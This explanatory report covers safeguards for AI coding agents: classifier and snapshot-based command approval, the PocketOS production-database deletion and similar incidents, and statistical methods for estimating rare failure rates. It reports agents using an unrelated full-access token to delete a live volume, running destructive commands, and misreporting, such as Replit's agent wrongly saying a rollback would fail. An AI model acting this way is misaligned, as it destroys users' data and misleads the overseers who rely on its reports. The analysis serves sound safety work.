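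The sandbox protects everything outside the project very well, because a command can't damage parts of the disk it can't reach. It doesn't protect Ana's exports folder, which is inside the project. Deleting that folder doesn't cross the sandbox boundary, so the command would normally run without review. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can take actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review never checks, and they do not expect this kind of system to offer guarantees.

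### Running the command before deciding

Claude Code's classifier isn't shown what the agent reads in the Makefile, so it can't determine what `make clean` will delete unless the user's messages or the agent's requests reveal it. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network switched off, and records which files the command changed and which secrets it read. A model then receives a short report of these effects along with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

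In one case, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The command ran the migration but also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, understandably, since the user had named that exact command. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script.

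Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked for also destroys a file. Each task had a matching version in which the tool was harmless. They ran auto mode in the real Claude Code software, but with models from other companies as agent and classifier, so the results reflect the design more than Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks under auto mode. When they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same two models, the rate fell to 6.9%.

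They also varied what the approving model could see, using Caper outside Claude Code.

| What the approving model sees | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects observed by running the command | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A model that sees only a command's text can prevent harm by being cautious, but it then also blocks most of the harmless counterparts of harmful commands. Adding predicted effects reduces the harm further but doesn't help the model distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones. Adding observed effects removes almost all of the false alarms. This suggests that making a classifier more cautious or more capable can't fully make up for missing information.

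The advantage is larger than it would be in everyday work because the tasks were designed so that the text reveals nothing. A command may also behave differently the next time it runs. The method works only on what a snapshot can restore. If a command sends a deletion request to a cloud provider, Caper can block the connection and report the attempt, but it can't run the deletion to see what would be lost.

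## A production database deleted in nine seconds: PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent sent a deletion request of this kind to a cloud provider and wiped the live production database used by customers of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car-rental businesses. None of the safeguards around the agent stopped the request, and the company recovered its data only because its hosting provider still had a copy.

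### From a staging task to a deleted database

Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the day after the deletion. The date of the deletion comes from the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* page. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Crane describes as Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS kept its database with the cloud company Railway on a volume, a virtual disk attached to a running program.

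The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match the ones the system expected. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume. To do that it needed an API token, a string of characters that works like a password when one program sends requests to another. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a request containing this instruction:

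```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

Railway's software deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data, and Railway stored each volume's backups on the volume itself, so those were deleted too. The newest backup Crane could still find was three months old.

The next morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration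 took 30 minutes once the two were in touch.

### Where the accounts differ

Crane's version of the task is probably right, but Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) gives a different one, in which the agent was optimizing infrastructure and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". In that version, the agent would have stretched a vague request, as in many of the cases that auto mode missed. Crane's post mentions no such command, and Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, also states that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

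The reports also disagree about the recovery. Techzine writes that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the last few months, which matches the situation on Saturday, when Crane had only the old backup. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) calls the restoration apparently complete. Crane confirmed the recovery and reported no remaining gaps.

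The restoration took 30 minutes, but the delay of about two days before it is harder to explain. Crane says he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes and quotes Cooper's reply, but later in the same post he complains that Cooper has not responded publicly. After the recovery, Crane said Cooper had stepped in fast "the moment he found out".

Both sides had reasons to present the incident in their own favor. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its product. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

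### Why none of the safeguards stopped it

The agent later quoted two written instructions, one against guessing and one against destructive git commands that the user had not requested. Crane says these are consistent with Cursor's standard instructions to the model and with PocketOS's own project rules. Both were prose, so nothing enforced them. The second didn't literally apply, because git manages source code and the deletion was a request to a hosting company. A sensible reader would extend the rule to databases, but a hook that enforced its exact wording would have let the request through.

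Cursor also advertises guardrails that can stop commands which might destroy a production environment. Crane doesn't say how he had configured them, and he mentions no approval prompt, so the agent could probably run shell commands on its own. A prompt might not have helped much, because it would have shown a web request with a long identifier, and a user with approval fatigue would probably have approved it. A filter for `volumeDelete` would have caught the request, but only if somebody had thought to add it.

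Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that every Railway token gives full access and can't be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. He says this token had the broadest scope, the whole account, but concedes that the process for creating tokens steered people towards more access than they needed. Crane seems to be wrong about environments and projects, but he has a point about operations. The only option Abdelwahab lists with finer permissions is a login method for outside apps. A token restricted to PocketOS's production environment, where its customers' domains presumably were, might still have been able to delete the production volume.

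Since August 2025, Railway has given customers 48 hours to restore a deleted volume, according to its *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025). This window applied only to deletions made by hand in Railway's dashboard. Deletions through the API took effect at once because, Abdelwahab explains, automated scripts had come to rely on requests running immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer called antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume with the same API request in *Postgress volume lost*, and a Railway employee replied that the API skips the 48-hour window.

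Staging and production were supposed to be separate. Railway advertises its environments as a way to keep an action in one from affecting another. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume as it exists in a particular environment. The agent's request named a volume, not an instance. If staging and production each had an instance of the same volume, deleting the volume would have removed both. This could explain the failure, but neither Crane nor Railway has confirmed it. The agent may instead have picked the wrong identifier.

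The backups failed because wiping a volume on Railway also deletes all its backups. Railway's documentation had warned of this in a list of caveats that Crane considers buried. Abdelwahab adds that the API request made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some may have survived. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up any backups. It isn't clear which of these copies Railway restored.

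### The agent's "confession"

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed principles it had violated and wrote that it had guessed that "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only". Crane presents this answer as the agent's on-the-record account, and the press repeated it widely.

Like the apologies in the issue reports, this list may not describe the actual cause. When the model wrote it, the conversation already included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question, so an apology listing broken rules was a likely continuation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* sensibly advises readers to be skeptical of details from the chatbot.

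The agent said it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume. Both claims can be checked against the session log, which Crane goes through on screen in ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. But no log can confirm that the agent "guessed", and whether it did affects the choice of remedy. If the model had mistaken the volume for a staging volume, a label saying "production" might have stopped it. Otherwise, only a block or a missing permission would have worked.

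### Limiting the harm after every check has missed

Containment means limiting how much damage a command can do once it runs. It adds a third factor to the formula for the residual rate:

rate of permanent loss = rate of severe errors × miss rate × share of losses that nobody can reverse

If 100 agent actions would each destroy important data, a gate that misses 17% of them, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test, lets 17 through. If people can restore the data in nine out of ten of those cases, about two of the 100 actions cause permanent loss. This assumes that restoring works as well for errors that get past the gate as for other errors. At PocketOS, the deletion that got past every check also removed the customer's own backups.

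**Narrow permissions.** If the only token the agent could reach had been limited to staging, Railway would have refused to delete a production volume. Keeping tokens out of files would have stopped the agent one step earlier. With Railway's newer connection for agents, the user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may touch, and gets a token that soon expires. An agent can still misuse a permission it is supposed to have, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong. Narrow permissions are also inconvenient, because a team has to create and renew many tokens, and an agent that lacks a permission stops until somebody grants it. People in a hurry tend to hand out a token that can do everything instead.

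A sandbox that restricts reading would have hidden the token if its file was outside the project folder, and a sandbox without network access would have blocked the deletion request. But many ordinary tasks, such as installing a library, need the network, and an agent that manages servers on Railway needs access to Railway. Allowing only that address would still have let the deletion through.

In a dry run, software reports what an operation would change without changing anything. In this case it could have reported the volume's name, its environment and the program using it, which would have shown that the target was production. Railway's dashboard already lets people review a list of changes before applying them. A dry run only helps if the provider requires it and somebody reads the result. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's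 name or approving by text message. An agent could easily look up the name and type it, so only approval by text message would guarantee that a person is involved, but it would also break every script that deletes volumes automatically.

Railway introduced **delayed deletion** for API requests within days of the incident, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). When a deletion request comes in, the software marks the volume for deletion and keeps the data for another 48 hours. This would have reduced PocketOS's loss to a short outage, because Crane noticed the deletion almost immediately.

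The delay costs the provider little, since it only has to store the data for two more days, but it can confuse customers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the success message had not mentioned the 48 hours, so a customer called meirelon saw deleted volumes still on the list, assumed the deletion had failed and kept repeating it. The delay is also short. If nobody looks at a system over the weekend, a volume deleted on Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon.

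Abdelwahab writes that "all deletes now soft delete for 48 hours", but replies in Railway's support forum suggest that this still doesn't cover some ways of losing data.

| How the data is lost | Can the customer still restore it? |
| --- | --- |
| Deleting a volume in the dashboard | Yes, for 48 hours |
| Deleting a volume through the API | Yes, for 48 hours since the change |
| Deleting a whole project from the command line | No, according to a support reply in June |
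| Wiping a volume without deleting it | Apparently not |
| Deleting tables with a database command | Apparently not |

An agent can make any of the following mistakes. The third row comes from *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, where whoszsubham (2026) reported losing a live database while clearing out empty projects. Support replied that deletions by command line or API were immediate and permanent, which contradicts Abdelwahab. The reply may have been out of date, or the change may have covered volumes but not whole projects. The evidence on wiping is a reply to muckenhammer-create (2026) in *Production Data Loss*. The last row comes from the thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, where a customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that Railway's safeguards cover deleting a volume, which is an event in its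 infrastructure, and that deleting tables inside a database is a very different case.

With a daily copy outside Railway, PocketOS would have lost at most one day of bookings instead of three months. Storing the copy on a different disk isn't enough by itself, because Railway's API can also delete backups. An agent with a full-access token could delete the volume and then the backups. The copy needs its own credentials, which the agent must not be able to find.

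Keeping the backup with a different company is safer still. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes a case without AI in which Google Cloud deleted the systems of a fund managing $124 billion. Replicating the data across regions did not prevent the deletion, but a backup with another company saved the fund. Such a copy requires storage and some setup work, and it adds a second place from which customer data could leak.

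Backups also have to last longer than it takes to notice the damage. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. That is long enough to notice a missing database, but if an agent corrupts one column and nobody notices for four months, every remaining backup will contain the corrupted column.

A test restore means loading a backup into an empty database and checking that the data is complete and recent. Monthly tests would probably have shown PocketOS before April that its newest independent copy was out of date. Railway recommends using logical dumps, files containing the contents of the tables, for this purpose because customers control them completely and can test them cheaply. A test still takes staff time and a spare database, and it is easy to put off because it has no visible benefit until someone needs the backup.

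### How well undo works

Undo has been measured mostly in test environments. Caper combined an undo with a better check, so its low rate of harm doesn't show what the undo achieves alone. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in just over a third of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues analysed. Neither result applies directly to a company's live database, where a restoration has to take account of everything people have done since.

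Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier data exists, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has yet acted on the change. PocketOS's earlier data was fully recorded, but only Railway had the authority to write it back, so Crane had to wait. By Saturday morning, the third condition had failed. Railway could restore the bookings, but it couldn't undo what had happened at the rental counters or the hours of manual work. Any bookings that customers entered into the three-month-old copy that weekend would also have needed merging with the recovered data.

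### Other deletions, and whether anyone could reverse them

Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The user, the investor Jason Lemkin, reported that the agent told him a rollback would not work. He tried it anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently. Replit responded by separating development databases from production databases, which is a form of narrow permission.

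The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services the previous December by deleting and recreating an environment. Amazon disputed this. It attributed the outage to a person's error in configuring access controls, and said that it affected only a cost-reporting service in one region. Both explanations could be true, since an agent can choose a destructive action and somebody can have given it too much access, as at PocketOS. Amazon's remedy, a mandatory second reviewer for access to production, makes sense under either explanation.

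These events often happen too fast for a person to stop. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, or more than 400 files a second. A user who noticed after ten seconds would already have lost thousands of files.

In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described how a Swedish television show lost a finished season, which then could not air. The agent reportedly had access to the production server, though its role in the loss is disputed. The outcome for the production company depends much more on whether another copy exists than on who or what deleted the files.

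The closest comparison to PocketOS is antjanlaban, the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume eleven days earlier with the same API request. That customer's post doesn't mention an agent. When asked whether Railway had any snapshot or backup, support answered that the deletion was permanent. If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, as Abdelwahab says, a copy of that data may have existed too. Crane had direct contact with the chief executive and a post that millions of people had seen. The other customer's thread closed automatically after a period without activity, and it doesn't show whether anyone at Railway looked for a copy.

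## Measuring a failure rate too low to see in ordinary tests

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes data in one task out of 10,000, and a company wants to know whether a new guardrail has made such deletions rarer. Many coding benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks. A test of 300 tasks has a 97% chance of showing no deletions without the guardrail, and a 98.5% chance with a guardrail that halves the rate. The company would probably see no deletions in either test, so it could not tell whether the guardrail worked. McAllister Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that for very rare outputs, a direct estimate will almost certainly be zero.

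### What zero failures can prove

Zero failures do set an upper limit on the rate. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs the rate could still be 1%, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one fails. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. For smaller samples, *Statistical design considerations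 for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At the zero-error threshold in the voting study, the system returned 33 answers, so the true error rate there could be almost 9%. AI companies also publish evaluations with no observed failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed none of the misbehaviour being tested for in 2,800 runs, but the true rate could still be about 1 in 930.

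The same arithmetic requires very long tests in other fields. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that such cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, which reports on Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016). Butler and Finelli found in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures seen so far, don't avoid the problem.

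The rule also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Running 300 tasks a hundred times each gives 30,000 runs but only 300 situations, and the situation that leads to a deletion may not be among them.

### Detecting a lower rate

Showing that a guardrail lowered a rare rate takes far more runs than setting a limit on it. The usual formula for comparing two rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of runs needed in each arm, meaning with and without the guardrail:

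n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, n is about 470,000. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives a slightly longer formula that leads to the same number.

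Halving a common failure is much easier to detect. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates that detecting a fall from 10% to 5% takes only 433 patients per group. Both studies would record roughly 45 failures in one arm and half as many in the other, because detection depends on the number of failures. For any rare rate p, detecting a halving takes about 47/p runs per arm. At the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in Tang and colleagues' logs, about one per 1,900 sessions, that means some 90,000 sessions with the guardrail and as many without it. A large vendor could collect that many, but most outside researchers could not.

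The rule of three is a poor shortcut here. Suppose 1,000 runs without a guardrail produce one failure and 1,000 runs with it produce none. The estimated failure rate without the guardrail is 0.1%, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% with it. Comparing these two numbers makes the guardrail appear to triple the failure rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who mix methods in this way can reach incoherent assessments.

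### Importance sampling

Nearly all the runs in such a test are successes, which say little about the failures. Importance sampling draws programs from an altered model that fails much more often and then corrects for the alteration. The correction is possible because multiplying the probabilities of a program's tokens gives the probability of the whole program. For each program x, the software computes p(x), the probability that the original model would write it, and q(x), the same for the altered model. A failure then counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

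estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures among k programs

Suppose a model can fail a task by writing either of two faulty programs, A and B, and the software draws 1,000 programs from the altered model.

| Faulty program | Original model, p | Altered model, q | Weight, p/q | Expected count | Count × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.00008 | 0.08 | 0.001 | 80 | 0.08 |
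| B | 0.00002 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 40 | 0.02 |

The weights add up to 0.10, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. A thousand programs from the original model would contain no failure about 90% of the time.

The weighted estimate becomes unstable when the altered model rarely writes a faulty program that accounts for much of the original model's failure rate. If the example also includes a faulty program C, which the original model writes with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.00001, the true failure rate rises to 0.0002 and C has a weight of 10. About 99% of batches don't contain C, so their estimates stay near 0.0001, half the true rate. In most of the others, C appears once and the estimate jumps to 0.0101, about 50 times the true rate. The average over many batches is correct, but the estimate from almost any single batch is far off.

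*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. It is hard to notice because the batch still contains plenty of failures. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, a single program supplied 99.1% of an estimate. When they altered the model a little more, that program did not appear in the new batch, and the estimate came out 283 times too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch by sampling only from the original model. The software periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished texts that the model's internal signals suggest are likely to end in the rare event.

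Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on five open models and 313 harmful requests. They weakened each model's internal signal associated with refusing a request. The estimates generally agreed with direct counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and the researchers report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The direct counts used 10,000 samples per request, which would contain only about one failure at that rate, so the counts can't confirm the lowest estimates very precisely.

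The failures were harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, not errors in code. The method also needs the model's weights, the internal numbers that most companies keep private. It relies on a second model to decide which answers are failures. If the second model wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate will settle at about 11 in 10,000, however many samples the software draws.

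Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the rate. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers was about 1 in 8 million, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 28%. An accurate rate for a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of the rate across users who word things differently.

### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE), a method Reichherzer and colleagues introduced in October 2026, estimates how often a model writes faulty code. It needs two versions of the model, from before and after fine-tuning, extra training that is meant here to make the fault rarer.

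In the amplifying step, the software reverses the effect of the fine-tuning on each token:

log p_α = log p_before + α × (log p_before − log p_after) + a constant

The constant makes the probabilities at each step add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned version, and 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values move past the earlier version, further from the fine-tuned one, and should make the fault more common. Suppose a program is secure or insecure depending on one token, and fine-tuning lowered the odds of the insecure token from 1:1,000 to 1:10,000. Raising α by 1 then multiplies the odds by ten, so they are 1:100 at α = 1 and even at α = 3.

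The failure rate can't keep growing tenfold per step, because it can't exceed 100%. A straight line drawn back from α = 1 on a logarithmic scale gives the earlier version's rate to within 2%. A line drawn from α = 3, where the curve has started to flatten, gives a rate about 16 times too high. The locating step therefore looks for the largest α before the curve bends. To find it, the step measures how far the amplified model's output probabilities have moved from the earlier version's, which doesn't require checking whether any program is faulty.

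In the estimating step, the software draws 1,024 programs at the chosen α and checks each one. In the main example 124 failed, or 12%. The token probabilities of the failing programs show how quickly each becomes more likely as α rises, and the average gives the slope of the line. The software follows this line back to α = 0 and α = −1:

estimated rate = rate at the chosen α × exp(slope × (target α − chosen α))

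It also computes an importance-sampling estimate from the same programs as a cross-check.

Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on one model, Qwen3-8B. In some tasks, the model had to write a single line of code, such as a comparison of two secret tokens. For that comparison, the insecure answer was a plain equality test, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. In other tasks, from the CWEval benchmark, the model had to write a whole function, and executable tests were used to find failures. The table compares ALE with importance sampling that uses checked trial runs to choose the altered model. "Typical error" is the median factor by which an estimate differed from a direct count.

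| | ALE | Importance sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical error, single lines (29 rates) | 1.36 | 1.19 |
| Programs checked | 14,300 | 56,100 |
| Programs generated | 50,200 | 56,100 |
| Typical error, whole functions (12 rates) | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Programs checked | 7,200 | 20,700 |
| Programs generated | 19,000 | 20,700 |

Thirty-seven of ALE's 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct count, at failure rates down to a few in 100,000. ALE's main advantage over importance sampling is that it requires less checking, which is useful when a person or a slow test has to do the checking.

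How many fewer programs ALE needs than direct counting depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Reichherzer and colleagues report 87 times fewer runs for an introductory example in which they picked four values of α by hand. On the single-line tasks, ALE itself generated about 3,600 programs per case and checked 1,024 of them. A direct count also lands within a factor of three about 91% of the time if the sample is large enough to contain four failures on average. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes 40,000 programs, so ALE generates roughly 11 times fewer and checks about 39 times fewer. At 1 in 1,000, ALE generates only slightly fewer programs than direct counting.

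ALE's worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high, both on whole functions. On some of these tasks, the amplified model rarely wrote the target's failing programs, and importance sampling then did much worse than ALE, with one estimate about 77 times too low. On another task, more than half of the amplified programs failed, so ALE gave no estimate. Reichherzer and colleagues added this safeguard after seeing the direct count. Without it, one estimate would have been 71 times too high.

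The failures at the lowest rates were not always severe. One task was to convert a YAML file without letting a malicious file run code. In two of the direct counts for this task, every failure was a program that used the safe loader but didn't catch an error. These programs failed the test, but their failures didn't show that a malicious file could do any harm. When real security holes are this rare, a small flaw in the test can account for the whole measured rate.

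ALE needs token probabilities from both versions of the model, and it needs fine-tuning that affects the failure in question. A company can run it on its own models, but a customer renting access usually can't. The tests used fixed prompts and short pieces of code, not agents issuing hundreds of commands. In principle, the same methods could evaluate a guardrail by counting as failures only the severely faulty programs it lets through. Neither Reichherzer and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues tried this.

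### Testing a guardrail on collected dangerous examples

Testing a guardrail on a collection of dangerous commands takes far fewer runs than waiting for them to turn up in ordinary use, where finding 300 would take three million runs at a rate of 1 in 10,000. If the guardrail misses 30 of 300 collected commands, its miss rate is 10%, give or take about 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic used this approach with its 52 overeager actions. Small collections can mislead just as small benchmarks can, since a guardrail that catches all of 50 examples could still miss nearly 6% of dangerous commands. Carter and Woolson cite a similar warning about medical tests with no false negatives in a small sample.

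The residual rate depends on both the miss rate and how often dangerous commands come up. The size of the collection doesn't show how often they come up, because it depends on how hard people looked. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises against using the reporting rates to assign frequencies to side effects. Searching for failures on purpose has the same limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

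The collection may also differ from the cases that come up in real use. Suppose a guardrail misses 5% of plain deletions and 50% of actions that rest on a misread permission. If the collection is 80% plain deletions and 20% misread permissions, the overall miss rate is 14%. If real use reverses those proportions, it is 41%. The miss rate of Yang's rule layer differed by a similar amount between two collections. Reporting a separate miss rate for each kind of danger lets users apply the mix they expect, but it doesn't account for dangers that nobody has noticed yet.

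### When fewer errors cost more

Even an accurate overall error rate can move in the wrong direction, because it counts a crash and a deleted database equally. Expected loss weights each type of failure by its cost:

expected loss per run = sum over all failure types of (rate × cost)

Suppose a crash costs $5 of somebody's time and a deletion costs $50,000. A team then adds a retry loop that removes most crashes but makes deletions slightly more common.

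| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes | 4% of runs | 1% of runs |
| Deletions | 1 in 10,000 runs | 2 in 10,000 runs |
| Overall error rate | 4.01% | 1.02% |
| Expected loss from crashes | $0.20 per run | $0.05 per run |
| Expected loss from deletions | $5.00 per run | $10.00 per run |
| Total expected loss | $5.20 per run | $10.05 per run |

After the change, the error rate falls by three quarters, but the expected loss almost doubles. A benchmark of 500 tasks would show about 20 crashes before the change and 5 after it, and probably no deletions either time.

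The weights have to reflect how much worse some errors are than others. In this example a deletion is 10,000 times as bad as a crash, but Rabanser and colleagues' weights run only from 0.25 to 1. With their weights, the total would fall from 0.0101 to 0.0027, and the retry loop would look like an improvement.

The rate of the costly failure is usually the least certain number in the calculation. If a team plays safe by using the upper limit from the rule of three, its comparison of guardrails will favour whichever one was tested longer, even if it is no better. After 3,000 runs without a deletion, the limit is 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected loss of $50 per run. After 30,000 such runs, the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the expected loss is $5.

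Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such attempts to be conservative can backfire when used to make decisions. They recommend starting with what is already known about the rate and updating it with the new data. Suppose experience with similar agents counts about as much as having seen one deletion in 10,000 runs. Adding 3,000 clean runs gives an average estimate of 1 in 13,000, or $3.85 per run. That estimate depends heavily on the experience with similar agents, but anyone who thinks those agents are a poor comparison can change the assumption and recalculate.
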